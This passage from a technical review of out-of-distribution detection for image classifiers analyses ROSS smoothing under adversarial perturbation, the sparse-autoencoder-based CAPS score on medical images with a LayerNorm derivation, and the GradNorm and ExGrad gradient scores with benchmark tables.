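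The case for ROSS is stronger when someone has altered the images to fool the detector. Stoica and colleagues used 40 gradient steps to change each pixel by a limited amount, lowering the base score for ID images or raising it for OOD images. The table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10 with GEN as the base score.

| Largest pixel change | Direction of attack | GEN | PRO-GEN | ROSS-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
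| 4/255 | Down | 52.36 | 71.85 | 71.95 |
| 4/255 | Up | 24.07 | 41.28 | 71.62 |
| 8/255 | Down | 26.04 | 55.99 | 56.85 |
| 8/255 | Up | 3.51 | 10.54 | 54.32 |

PRO already searches for low scores, which helps against downward attacks but much less against upward ones. ROSS handles both about equally well, though its AUROC is close to chance under the strongest attacks. These results don't include the median alone, so the stability bonus may contribute little here too. These attacks targeted the base score rather than ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS directly. That attack was weaker, but they tested it with only five noisy copies.

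The protection makes detection worse on unaltered images. According to the supplement to *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, ROSS-GEN's AUROC on these images was 91.15% at a noise level of 0.025 and 84.72% at the standard level of 0.1. Plain GEN reached 90.30% in the PRO experiments on a default CIFAR-10 network. Under the strongest upward attack, ROSS-GEN's AUROC at the lower noise level was 18.94%. Someone who expects unfamiliar images but no attacker should therefore use much less noise than the standard level.

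The 25 copies add little delay on a GPU, which can process them together. Stoica and colleagues measured 11.43 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for plain MSP. The number of operations still grows 25-fold, so a system that already fully uses its GPU would slow down much more.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

| Purpose | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Test a direction with a known meaning, such as a class concept | Signed shift of the predicted class's logit | Other logits may move with it |
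| Detect any change in the logits, including their overall level | Length of the logit change | Some changes leave the prediction equally secure |
| See whether the prediction is losing ground to its main rival | Change in margin | Fix both classes before perturbing |
| Measure how far the reported probabilities move | KL divergence | Depends on confidence and temperature |
| Measure average sensitivity at a chosen noise size | Variance over repeated noise | Eight runs give an error of about 53% |
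| Measure the local slope with few classes | Exact Jacobian norm | Says little about larger perturbations |
| Estimate how often noise would change the answer | Share of label changes | Rare changes need thousands of runs |
| Look for the worst case nearby | Lowest score in a neighbourhood | One bad direction decides the result |
| Score images that an attacker may have altered | Median score under noise | Strong noise hurts detection on unaltered images |

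## A worked case: perturbing along class concepts in medical images

CAPS (Class-conditioned Activation Perturbations) uses the signed shift of the predicted class's logit as its OOD score. Chhetri and colleagues published it in June 2026 for medical image classifiers. Their classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together with one extra vector, the class token. By the last layer, this token summarises the whole image and is the only input to the classification head.

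The method has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, explained below, on the class-token activations.
2. For each class $c$, find the 20 autoencoder features that are most active on average in its training images. Add up their directions and scale the sum to length one, which gives a concept vector $v_c$.
3. For a new image, record the final-layer activation $h$, the predicted class and its logit.
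4. Replace $h$ with $h + \beta v_c$, where $\beta$ sets the strength, run the rest of the network, and subtract the old logit from the new one.
5. Flag the image as OOD if the logit rose by more than a threshold that keeps 95% of held-out ID images.

The idea is that an ID image already has the typical features of its class, so adding more of them should barely raise the logit. An OOD image that the classifier has put in the same class should lack some of those features, so adding them can raise the logit more.

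### From a sparse autoencoder to one direction per class

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $s_i(h)$, most of them zero or close to it. Its decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results:

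$$h \approx \bar h = b + \sum_i s_i(h)\,d_i$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations:

$$\|h - \bar h\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|s(h)\|_1$$

The penalty increases the training loss when the SAE uses many features at once. Without it, the SAE could spread every image over the whole dictionary, and a single direction would mean little. Researchers hope the penalty will make each feature respond to one recognisable pattern, such as the opening at the lower end of the stomach.

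The concept vector turns out to be close to something simpler. Let $\mu_i^c$ be the average activation of feature $i$ over the training images of class $c$. The decoder is linear, so the average reconstruction of those images is

$$b + \sum_i \mu_i^c\,d_i$$

CAPS keeps the 20 terms with the largest averages, drops the weights $\mu_i^c$ and the constant $b$, and normalises the sum. Judging from the formulas, $v_c$ roughly approximates the direction from $b$ to the class centre. Computing a class centre does not require an SAE, but Chhetri and colleagues do not test one in place of $v_c$. That comparison would show whether the SAE improves detection or only makes the result easier to explain.

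Without the weights, a feature with an average activation of 8 counts the same as one with an average of 0.5, provided their directions are equally long. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) describes methods that do weight features by their average activation, but they are for steering, which means adding directions to a language model's activations to change what it writes. Even there, performance levelled off or fell as the number of features grew from 100 to 1,500, and some partly random selections beat the 100 top-ranked features.

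Features picked by average activation also don't necessarily distinguish one class from another. A feature for the lighting common to all endoscopic images could enter the top 20 for every class. This seems to be a minor problem on ordinary photographs. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, trained an SAE on the class tokens of an ImageNet classifier and took the 5% of features most active for each of the 1,000 classes. These sets hardly overlapped, except between related classes such as breeds of cat. Two kinds of retinal scan may resemble each other more than most pairs of ImageNet classes do, so the overlap should be measured again on medical data.

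A highly active feature may also have little effect on the output. Chhetri and colleagues cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, to support choosing features with high activations, but that paper's main finding was that the features that best described the input in two language models were rarely the ones that changed the output in an understandable way. Excluding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that typically only 10–15% of SAE features in the deeper layers of an image model had a strong, focused effect on its output.

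SAE features also depend on the random starting point of training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on one layer of a language model, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. SAEs with the kind of penalty that CAPS uses were more stable than the main alternative, which keeps a fixed number of features per input. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur carry most of the signal that matters for predictions. A sum of 20 strong features may therefore vary less from one training run to another than the individual features do. Chhetri and colleagues report no repeated SAE training, so the effect on CAPS is unknown.

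### The logit shift through LayerNorm

A fixed vector for each class is useless when only a linear layer follows it, but vision transformers apply layer normalisation (LayerNorm) before the linear head. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's $d$ entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat h = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^d (h_k - \mu)^2$$

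Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* that $\hat h$ always has length $\sqrt d$. LayerNorm therefore keeps the direction of the centred activation and discards its length. Real networks also multiply each entry by a learned scale and add a learned bias. The derivation leaves both out because the scale can be absorbed into the head's weights and the biases cancel in the shift.

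Let $w$ be the head's weight vector for the predicted class, so that its logit is $\ell = w \cdot \hat h$. The lemma in the CAPS paper is a first-order approximation for small $\beta$:

$$\Delta \ell \approx \beta\, w^\top J(h)\, v$$

Here $J(h)$ is the Jacobian of LayerNorm at $h$. The product $J(h)v$ can be worked out in four steps:

1. Adding $\beta v$ to $h$ moves the centred activation $h - \mu$ by $\beta \tilde v$, where $\tilde v$ is $v$ minus the mean of its own entries.
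2. The standard deviation changes by about $\beta(\hat h \cdot v)/d$. It grows if the activation already points along $v$.
3. By the quotient rule, $\hat h$ changes by about $\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\left[\tilde v - \frac{\hat h \cdot v}{d}\,\hat h\right]$.
4. Taking the dot product with $w$, and using $w \cdot \hat h = \ell$, gives the shift of the logit:

$$\Delta \ell \approx \frac{\beta}{\sigma}\left[\,w \cdot \tilde v - \frac{(\hat h \cdot v)\,\ell}{d}\,\right]$$

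The first term in the bracket is the gain from adding the concept, and is the same for every image with the same predicted class. The second term is the loss from LayerNorm, which shrinks everything already in the vector to keep its length at $\sqrt d$. This loss is largest for images that are well aligned with the concept and have a high logit, so their logits rise the least.

Chhetri and colleagues give an equivalent formula in terms of $h - \mu$ and emphasise the alignment $\hat h \cdot v$. The rearranged form above shows that the score also includes the predicted logit $\ell$ and the scale $\sigma$.

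### An example in four dimensions

In this example, $d = 4$, $v = (1, 0, 0, -1)/\sqrt 2$ and $w = (2, 0, 0, -2)$. Both vectors already have mean zero, so $w \cdot \tilde v = 4/\sqrt 2 \approx 2.83$. The table applies the formula to three activations that also have mean zero.

| Activation $h$ | Scale $\sigma$ | Alignment $\hat h \cdot v$ | Logit before | Approximate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, −2) | 1.41 | 2 | 5.66 | 0 |
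| (0, 2, −2, 0) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | $2\beta$ |
| (0, 4, −4, 0) | 2.83 | 0 | 0 | $\beta$ |

The first activation points exactly along $v$, and the two terms in the bracket cancel. Adding more of $v$ only makes the vector longer, and LayerNorm removes the extra length. The logit therefore stays at 5.66, as it should for a familiar image under CAPS. This is the highest logit the class can reach, because $\hat h$ has length 2 and $w$ has length 2.83.

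The second activation contains none of the concept, so nothing offsets the gain. CAPS gives it a high score, as intended.

The third activation is the second one doubled. LayerNorm maps both to the same $\hat h$, so the classifier gives them the same logits and confidence. But the third activation's shift is only half as large, because a perturbation of fixed length turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. CAPS would therefore rate the third input as more familiar than the second, despite their identical logits.

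### The logit and the scale inside the score

CAPS is partly a maximum-logit score. When the alignment is positive, a higher logit lowers the shift, so the image counts as more familiar under both CAPS and maximum logit. If $v$ points in exactly the same direction as the centred $w$, as in the example, the alignment is proportional to the logit, and the score depends only on the predicted class, $\ell$ and $\sigma$. The angle between $v$ and $w$ would show how close each trained classifier comes to this case, but Chhetri and colleagues do not report it.

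The formula also shows how much the scale $\sigma$ could matter. Suppose the final layer has 384 dimensions, as in the small vision transformer, and $w \cdot \tilde v = 1$. Suppose also that an ID image has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept vector and a logit of 10, while an OOD image has a similarity of 0.3 and a logit of 6. The bracket is then 0.69 for the ID image and 0.91 for the OOD image, so the OOD image correctly gets the higher value. But if the ID image's $\sigma$ were less than 76% of the OOD image's, the ID image would get the higher score. These numbers are invented, and the scales could just as well differ in the direction that helps CAPS.

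With a larger $\beta$ the approximation fails, but the exact shift is no harder to compute:

$$\Delta \ell = \frac{\sigma \ell + \beta\, w \cdot \tilde v}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 2\beta\sigma(\hat h \cdot v)/d + \beta^2\|\tilde v\|^2/d}} - \ell$$

This follows from applying LayerNorm to $h + \beta v$, and it means CAPS at the final layer doesn't need a second run of the head. It gives the following shifts for the three activations in the example.

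| $\beta$ | (2, 0, 0, −2) | (0, 2, −2, 0) | (0, 4, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.89 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.44 | 4.92 |
| Very large | 0 | 5.66 | 5.66 |

When $\beta$ is very large, the perturbation outweighs the original activation, and all images with the same predicted class end up with the same logit. The shift is that constant minus the original logit, so CAPS ranks images within each predicted class exactly as the much older maximum logit score does, and only the constants differ between classes. Increasing $\beta$ gradually removes the influence of scale and alignment and brings CAPS closer to this limit. The paper gives no value for $\beta$, so it is unclear how close the published results are to it.

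The sign of the logit shift also matters, because Chhetri and colleagues describe ID images as having small logit changes, but their rule flags only large rises. If $v$ and $w$ point in different directions, the bracket can be negative, and the logit then falls. An image whose logit falls sharply is sensitive to the perturbation, yet CAPS gives it a very low score, as if it were clearly ID. A small $\sigma$ enlarges the shift, so it lowers the score when the bracket is negative and raises it when the bracket is positive.

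Chhetri and colleagues do not test how much each part contributes. They include maximum logit as a baseline, which covers $\ell$, but they include no baseline for the scale $\sigma$. For the histopathology data, they plot the cosine similarity between activations and concept vectors, which tends to be higher for ID images. They don't report how well this similarity works as a score by itself. Besides the general controls for confidence and feature norm, an easy check for CAPS is to make $\beta$ proportional to $\sigma$. The shift then depends only on $\hat h$ and the predicted class, so the second and third activations in the example would get the same score.

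Oh and colleagues provide independent support for the alignment premise. In their ImageNet experiments, OOD images activated the main features of their predicted class more weakly than real members of that class did, and barely activated the features of other classes. The signal is a matter of degree, because a typical OOD image has some of the features of its predicted class, which is probably why the classifier chose that class.

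### Results on three kinds of medical image

All three experiments hold out some classes of a medical dataset and treat them as OOD:

- The retinal scans come from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the layers of the retina in cross-section. The ID classes are healthy eyes and eyes with abnormal blood-vessel growth. Swelling caused by diabetes and drusen (small deposits under the retina) are OOD.
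- The histopathology images show stained tissue from the large bowel. Two tissue types linked to cancer are OOD, and the remaining types are ID.
- Kvasir-v2 contains endoscopic images of the digestive tract. Three healthy landmarks (the lower stomach opening, the lower end of the oesophagus and the start of the large bowel) are ID, and five other classes are OOD.

The training sets contain 63,520 retinal scans, 75,237 histopathology images and 2,400 endoscopic images. Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then FPR95, both in percent. NECO, like ViM, is based on the geometry of the representations.

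| Score | OCT | Histopathology | Kvasir-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 93.67 / 24.80 | 95.28 / 23.17 | 79.58 / 55.38 |
| Maximum logit | 83.84 / 38.08 | 93.37 / 23.81 | 63.64 / 67.90 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.24 / 28.45 | 93.53 / 26.44 | 84.10 / 40.68 |
| ViM | 89.79 / 28.72 | 93.56 / 25.67 | 82.64 / 40.74 |
| NECO | 84.81 / 36.38 | 94.67 / 23.84 | 59.96 / 71.86 |
| MSP | 51.81 / 96.38 | 92.23 / 32.36 | 50.99 / 97.20 |

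The OCT result is the strongest evidence for CAPS. CAPS's AUROC there is almost ten points above maximum logit's, so the alignment or the scale must add something to the logit. It also beats Mahalanobis distance by 3.4 points. On histopathology it leads NECO by only 0.6 points, and its FPR95 is within a point of maximum logit's. Chhetri and colleagues report neither error bars nor repeated training runs, so a lead this small could disappear with a different random seed.

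On Kvasir, CAPS does worse than both Mahalanobis distance and ViM, with an FPR95 nearly 15 points higher than theirs. How much this matters in practice depends on how many unfamiliar images a clinic sees.

Numerical rounding probably explains the near-random results for MSP on OCT and Kvasir. The paper reports the same AUROC for the energy score as for maximum logit on both datasets, which happens when the top logit is far above all the others. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, softmax rounds the top probability to exactly 1 once its logit leads by about 17. Many images would then tie at a confidence of 1, and MSP couldn't rank them. If this explanation is right, beating MSP by 42 points on OCT doesn't show that the method works well, and maximum logit and Mahalanobis distance are the fairer comparisons.

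These experiments cover only new classes within a familiar type of image. Chhetri and colleagues also mention changes in imaging protocols and patient populations when they introduce the problem, but they don't test images from another kind of scanner or images that are plainly of the wrong type.

They also do not show whether the perturbation is needed. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) measure similarity directly with a method called SAID, which computes the cosine similarity between an image's SAE activations and the average for its predicted class, then averages the result over several layers. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, SAID's average AUROC on images of new classes was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for Mahalanobis distance and 75.3% for maximum logit. SAID performed better with several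 layers than with only the last one on every dataset. SAID and CAPS have not been compared on the same images, but a version of SAID restricted to the final layer would be a natural baseline for CAPS.

### Why Kvasir is harder

Chhetri and colleagues attribute the weaker Kvasir result to having only 800 training images per class, which they argue is too few for the SAE to learn specific enough directions. They had tried to prevent this by first training the SAE on GastroNet-5M, a large collection of endoscopic images. Performance on Kvasir also varied noticeably with $\beta$ and the number of features per class, but was largely stable on the other two datasets.

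Research on language models makes the explanation plausible. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAE features generally recur more often across random seeds as training data grows. But more data helps only if the SAE's other settings are suitable. At one billion training tokens (words or parts of words), about 64% of features were stable when each input could use 64 features, but almost none were when it could use 256.

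An earlier experiment suggests that the SAE isn't the whole problem. In *NERO*, Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025) used the same three ID and five OOD classes, also with 800 training images per ID class. Their transformer, DeiT-S, was pretrained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas the one in the CAPS experiment was pretrained on GastroNet-5M. NERO is a detector that compares how much each unit contributes to the prediction. The table gives AUROC in percent.

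| Score on Kvasir-v2 | NERO experiment (2025) | CAPS experiment (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.05 | 50.99 |
| Maximum logit | 85.77 | 63.64 |
| Mahalanobis | 94.50 | 84.10 |
| ViM | 93.88 | 82.64 |
| NERO | 92.73 | 76.58 |

None of these scores uses an SAE, and all of them did at least ten points worse in the CAPS experiment. The number of images was the same, so the classifier's starting weights or training more likely caused the drop. CAPS's 79.58% is also below what plain MSP achieved on the earlier network. The small dataset may still explain why CAPS trails Mahalanobis distance, but a fair test would run CAPS on the 2025 classifier.

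The large-$\beta$ limit suggests another reason for the instability. As $\beta$ grows, the performance of CAPS should move towards that of maximum logit, apart from the constants for each class. On Kvasir, this would mean a fall from about 80% towards 64%. On histopathology, the two scores are only two points apart, so $\beta$ would hardly matter. OCT fits this explanation less well, because performance was stable there despite a ten-point gap. Perhaps the values of $\beta$ tested on OCT were small compared with the activations. The limit also doesn't explain the effect of the number of features, which changes $v$.

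The instability makes CAPS harder to use, because a hospital can't find the best $\beta$ from ID images alone and may have only a few examples of other diseases to tune on.

### The clinician's review

A detector built on concepts should be easier to explain to a doctor than one built on distance in 384 dimensions. To check whether the SAE features mean anything clinically, Chhetri and colleagues took the leading features for each class and collected the 20 validation images that activated each one most. They then added contrasting OOD images, which the classifier had confidently assigned to the same class although they barely activated the feature. They asked a blinded clinical expert to describe what the images in each group had in common and pick out any that didn't belong.

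The expert consistently found shared patterns. Some were anatomical, such as the lower opening of the stomach or the opening of the appendix. Others were traces of bile or stool. The expert also picked out the OOD images and noted that they lacked the features the rest of their group shared.

This is useful evidence that the features are recognisable, but it comes from a single expert. The paper doesn't report how many groups the expert judged, how many had a clear theme, or how often the expert missed the OOD image. The review also had no control groups of random images from the same class, which would show how much the SAE adds. Any 20 images of the lower stomach are likely to show its opening, so an expert could find the same pattern in a random sample.

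Chhetri and colleagues made the second task easier by selecting OOD images with negligible activation. Oh and colleagues found that OOD images usually activate the features of their predicted class to some extent. An expert might also spot an image of diseased tissue because of the disease, regardless of its SAE activations. A harder test would include OOD images that activate the feature strongly, since CAPS is most likely to accept these.

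The expert judged individual features, but the score uses the sum of 20 of them. The sum may not have a clear meaning even if each feature does, and we can't tell from a large logit shift which feature was missing. Perturbing along one feature at a time would give a more specific explanation, but would require 20 closed-form calculations per image.

The stool traces show why the features are worth inspecting. Staining is common at the start of the large bowel, but it depends on how well the bowel was cleaned before the examination and is a poor guide to the anatomy. If that feature makes up a large share of the concept vector, CAPS could flag a healthy, well-cleaned bowel as unfamiliar and accept a diseased, stained one. A doctor who sees the feature's top images can notice this and remove the feature from the sum, which isn't possible with a plain Mahalanobis distance.

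## Separating sensitivity from confidence and feature size

Chhetri and colleagues designed CAPS to measure missing concepts, but it also contains the predicted logit and the scale of the activation. Other sensitivity scores have a similar problem, because the strength of a response depends partly on how confident the classifier already was and partly on the feature norm. One ordinary pass through the network gives both, so a sensitivity score justifies its extra passes only if it still separates ID from OOD inputs after we account for them.

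Suppose a perturbation changes the logits of two inputs in the same way, lowering the predicted class's logit by 1, raising one rival's by 1 and leaving the other rival's unchanged.

| | Logits before | Logits after | Probability of the predicted class, before | Probability of the same class, after | New label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 8, 0, 0 | 7, 1, 0 | 0.9993 | 0.9966 | No |
| Input B | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.576 | 0.212 | Yes |

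The probability falls by 0.0027 for input A and by 0.364 for input B, 134 times as much. The logits moved equally, so the whole difference comes from the inputs' different starting points. Input B's prediction is less secure, so a score that ranks it as more fragile isn't wrong, but MSP would have ranked it as more suspicious without any perturbation.

### How softmax saturation hides the response

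The derivative of each softmax probability with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_j)$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. All these derivatives approach 0 as the top probability approaches 1, which is the same saturation that weakens PRO's search on confident inputs. By the chain rule, the gradient of a probability with respect to the input is

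$$\nabla p_i = p_i\Big(\nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Big)$$

Novak and colleagues turned this into a formula for the size of the whole Jacobian. Their derivation has four steps:

1. Assume that every logit's gradient has the same squared length $M$, for all classes and all inputs.
2. Ignore the products between the gradients of different logits, as if these gradients were at right angles.
3. Give one class the probability $p$ and divide the remaining $1-p$ equally among the other $n-1$ classes.
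4. Add up the squared lengths of all the rows of the Jacobian and take the square root.

The result is

$$\|J\|_F \approx \frac{\sqrt{M}}{n-1}\,(1-p)\sqrt{n^2p^2 + n - 2}$$

Novak and colleagues let $p$ be the probability of the true class, because they wanted to relate the Jacobian to the loss. The same algebra works for the predicted class, whose probability a detector can see. For ten classes, the formula gives these values, in units of $\sqrt M$:

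| Confidence | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.300 |
| 0.40 | 0.327 |
| 0.50 | 0.319 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 0.0114 |
| 0.999 | 0.00115 |

Raising confidence from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the norm about 28-fold, even though the logits stay equally steep. Above 0.9, the norm is roughly proportional to $1-p$. Below 0.5, the norm hardly changes with confidence, so confidence explains little of any difference in norm between two inputs in that range.

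The formula depends heavily on the first assumption. Novak and colleagues support it with a theoretical argument about infinitely wide networks and report that norms measured on CIFAR-10 test images followed the predicted relationship. That agreement doesn't show that the logits are equally steep everywhere. If confidence alone can change the norm by several orders of magnitude, the relationship will look tight even when some inputs have logits two or three times as steep as others, a difference that could still help a detector.

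The second step can also mislead. With two classes, the exact norm is

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{2}\;p(1-p)\,\|\nabla(z_1 - z_2)\|$$

If both logits have the same gradient, they rise and fall together and the probabilities don't change, but the approximation still gives a response of $2p(1-p)\sqrt M$. In the exact version, $p(1-p)$ depends only on confidence, and the last factor is the steepness of the top class's lead.

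### Confident mistakes look stable

Novak and colleagues also compared the Jacobian norm with the loss on individual test images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using fully connected networks that fitted their training sets almost perfectly. Most of the images with the very largest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

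Saturation explains this. If a network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99999999, then $1-p$ is a million times smaller than at a confidence of 0.99, and the norm shrinks by about the same factor. These were errors on ordinary test images, but saturation also makes confident predictions on OOD inputs look stable.

### Measuring the response in log-odds

One way around saturation is to measure the change in the log-odds of the predicted class instead of its probability:

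$$\log\frac{p_{\text{top}}}{1-p_{\text{top}}} = z_{\text{top}} - \log\sum_{j \ne \text{top}} e^{z_j}$$

Input A's log-odds fall from 7.31 to 5.69, and input B's from 0.31 to −1.31. Both fall by 1.62, so the two inputs now get the same score. The gradient shows why:

$$\nabla \log\frac{p_{\text{top}}}{1-p_{\text{top}}} = \sum_{j\ne \text{top}} \frac{p_j}{1-p_{\text{top}}}\,(\nabla z_{\text{top}} - \nabla z_j)$$

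The weights on the rival classes add up to 1 however confident the classifier is, so the formula gives an average of how steeply the top class's lead over each rival changes, with more weight on stronger rivals. ODIN's high temperature also undoes saturation, but it weights all rivals almost equally. Computing the log-odds directly from the logits, as in the first formula, avoids the rounding that probably spoiled MSP in the CAPS experiments.

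Measuring sensitivity in log-odds rather than probability removes the factor of $p(1-p)$, but sensitivity can still be correlated with confidence. Confident inputs may tend to have steeper logits, for instance because their features are larger, so the correlation has to be measured.

### GradNorm and its two factors

The GradNorm score consists entirely of feature size and confidence, although it seems to measure sensitivity. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) computes it from the KL divergence between the classifier's output and a uniform prediction, which gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$. The score is the sum of the absolute values of this divergence's derivatives with respect to the final layer's weights. A higher score means that the input is more likely to be ID.

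The calculation takes three steps, at a temperature of 1:

1. The derivative of the divergence with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1/C$.
2. The logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the derivative with respect to the weight on feature $h_i$ is $h_i(p_k - 1/C)$.
3. Adding up the absolute values over all features and classes gives a product:

$$S = \Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_k \Big|p_k - \frac{1}{C}\Big|\Big)$$

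The first factor is the feature norm, measured here by adding up absolute values instead of squares. The second is the distance of the output from a uniform prediction, essentially another measure of confidence. Huang and colleagues themselves derive this split, which is exact. For example, an input with a feature norm of 10 and probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 9.33, as does an input with a norm of 28 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The score requires no backward pass and contains no information beyond these two factors.

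The product is still a useful detector. The table gives averages, in percent, over four OOD datasets (plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures) for a ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature norm alone | 74.65 | 71.00 |
| Distance from uniform alone | 81.66 | 73.18 |
| GradNorm (the product) | 86.31 | 54.70 |
| MSP | 79.29 | 76.96 |
| Energy | 82.74 | 71.03 |

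The product performs much better than either factor alone, so on this network the feature norm contains information that the probabilities lack. The advantage varies with the network. On a DenseNet, GradNorm had an AUROC of 88.07%, against 87.30% for the energy score, though its FPR95 was ten points lower. Among ResNets of different sizes, tripling the width reduced its AUROC from 84.63% to 78.89%.

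Huang and colleagues also replaced the uniform target with the network's predicted class. The pattern reversed, with smaller gradients for ID inputs, and the two groups overlapped much more. The same algebra suggests why. The second factor becomes $2(1-p_{\text{top}})$, which is small when confidence is high, while the first factor is unchanged. On this network, ID inputs tend to have larger features and higher confidence, so the first factor raises their score while the second now lowers it.

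### Whether the gradient adds anything

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, tested whether scores like GradNorm need gradients at all. They also built a gradient score of their own, ExGrad. It takes each class in turn as the label, measures the size of the gradient of that label's log-probability, and averages these sizes using the network's own probabilities as weights. For the final layer, this again splits into two factors:

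$$S = 2\Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\Big)$$

The second factor is largest when the output is uniform, so a high ExGrad score is meant to indicate an OOD input.

Igoe and colleagues first used the six pairs formed by taking one of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the ID dataset and another as OOD. They then repeated the comparison on the ImageNet benchmark and type of network that Huang and colleagues had used. The table gives average AUROC in percent.

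| Score | Six small dataset pairs | ImageNet, four OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| GradNorm's output factor alone | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| ExGrad | 92.5 | 69.4 |
| ExGrad's output factor alone | 93.3 | 79.9 |
| Energy | 91.0 | 82.7 |
| Energy times feature norm | 89.6 | 87.9 |

On the small datasets, both gradient scores did worse on average than their output factors alone. The differences in averages are smaller than the spread between dataset pairs, but their direction is fairly consistent. GradNorm's output factor alone beat GradNorm on five of the six pairs. The exception was CIFAR-10 with SVHN as OOD, where including the feature norm raised AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%.

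The feature norm helps on ImageNet, as Huang and colleagues found. But multiplying it by the energy score needs no gradient and works better than GradNorm on all four OOD datasets. Igoe and colleagues raised the product's average to 91.7% by defining the norm differently, though they acknowledge that they chose this definition using the test data.

ExGrad probably collapses on ImageNet for the same reason that the pattern reverses when the predicted class is the target. Its output factor is large for OOD inputs, but the feature norm on this network is larger for ID inputs, so the two partly cancel when multiplied. Igoe and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and it doesn't account for one of their results. When they reversed ExGrad's output factor, both factors should have been larger for ID inputs, but multiplying the reversed factor by the norm still lowered AUROC from 79.9% to 74.8%.

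That last result seems to come almost entirely from the feature norm. On each of the four OOD datasets, it is within half a point of the AUROC that Huang and colleagues reported for the norm by itself. This would happen if the reversed factor hardly varied between images, for example if the code averaged over the 1,000 classes instead of summing them. The factor would still rank images the same way by itself, but the product would follow the norm. Anyone who multiplies scores should check how much each one varies.

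Gradients from earlier layers don't split into these two factors, so they could contain more information, but including them lowered AUROC in two studies. This is evidence against the hypothesis that an unfamiliar input produces large gradients because the network would have to learn new features to handle it. If that were so, including the feature-extracting layers should help. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues found that GradNorm's AUROC was 86.31% with the final layer's weights and 81.14% with all weights. Igoe and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a score that measures the gradient for the new input and for one training example from each class together. Its AUROC was 92.5% for the final layer and 78.7% for the whole network.

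These results count against the explanation based on missing features, but they don't rule out useful information in earlier layers. A weak score can still improve a strong one if the two make different mistakes, and neither paper tested the early gradients together with confidence and feature norm. The exact split also applies only to the final layer's weights, so perturbing an earlier hidden layer may provide new information, though this would need to be tested experimentally.

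### Why feature size differs between ID and OOD inputs

Confidence and feature norm are related. If the final layer has no biases, doubling the representation doubles all the logits. Doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, for example, raises the confidence from 0.665 to 0.867. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports that larger feature norms go with larger logits and higher class probabilities.

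The feature norm can therefore change a probability-based sensitivity score even when the logits change by the same amount. If a perturbation lowers the top logit by 0.5 and raises the runner-up by 0.5, confidence falls by 0.215 for the shorter feature vector and by 0.152 for the longer one.

Training can lower the loss by enlarging the features of known classes, because once an image is on the correct side of the decision boundary, a longer feature vector raises the probability of its true class. Images of unseen classes pass through the same weights, but training does not directly enlarge their features. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives this as a reason why such images often have smaller feature norms, but also notes that unrecognisable or deliberately altered images can activate a network strongly.

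*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues more specifically that scores such as maximum logit mostly detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. For example, a cat-dog classifier has learned to respond to features such as ears and fur. An airplane activates few of these features, and the classifier has no wing detector to activate instead.

In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes had an average of about ten features with an activation above 1, while images of the four new classes had about six. The smaller norm for new classes therefore reflects fewer strongly active features and not just a uniform shrinking of all features.

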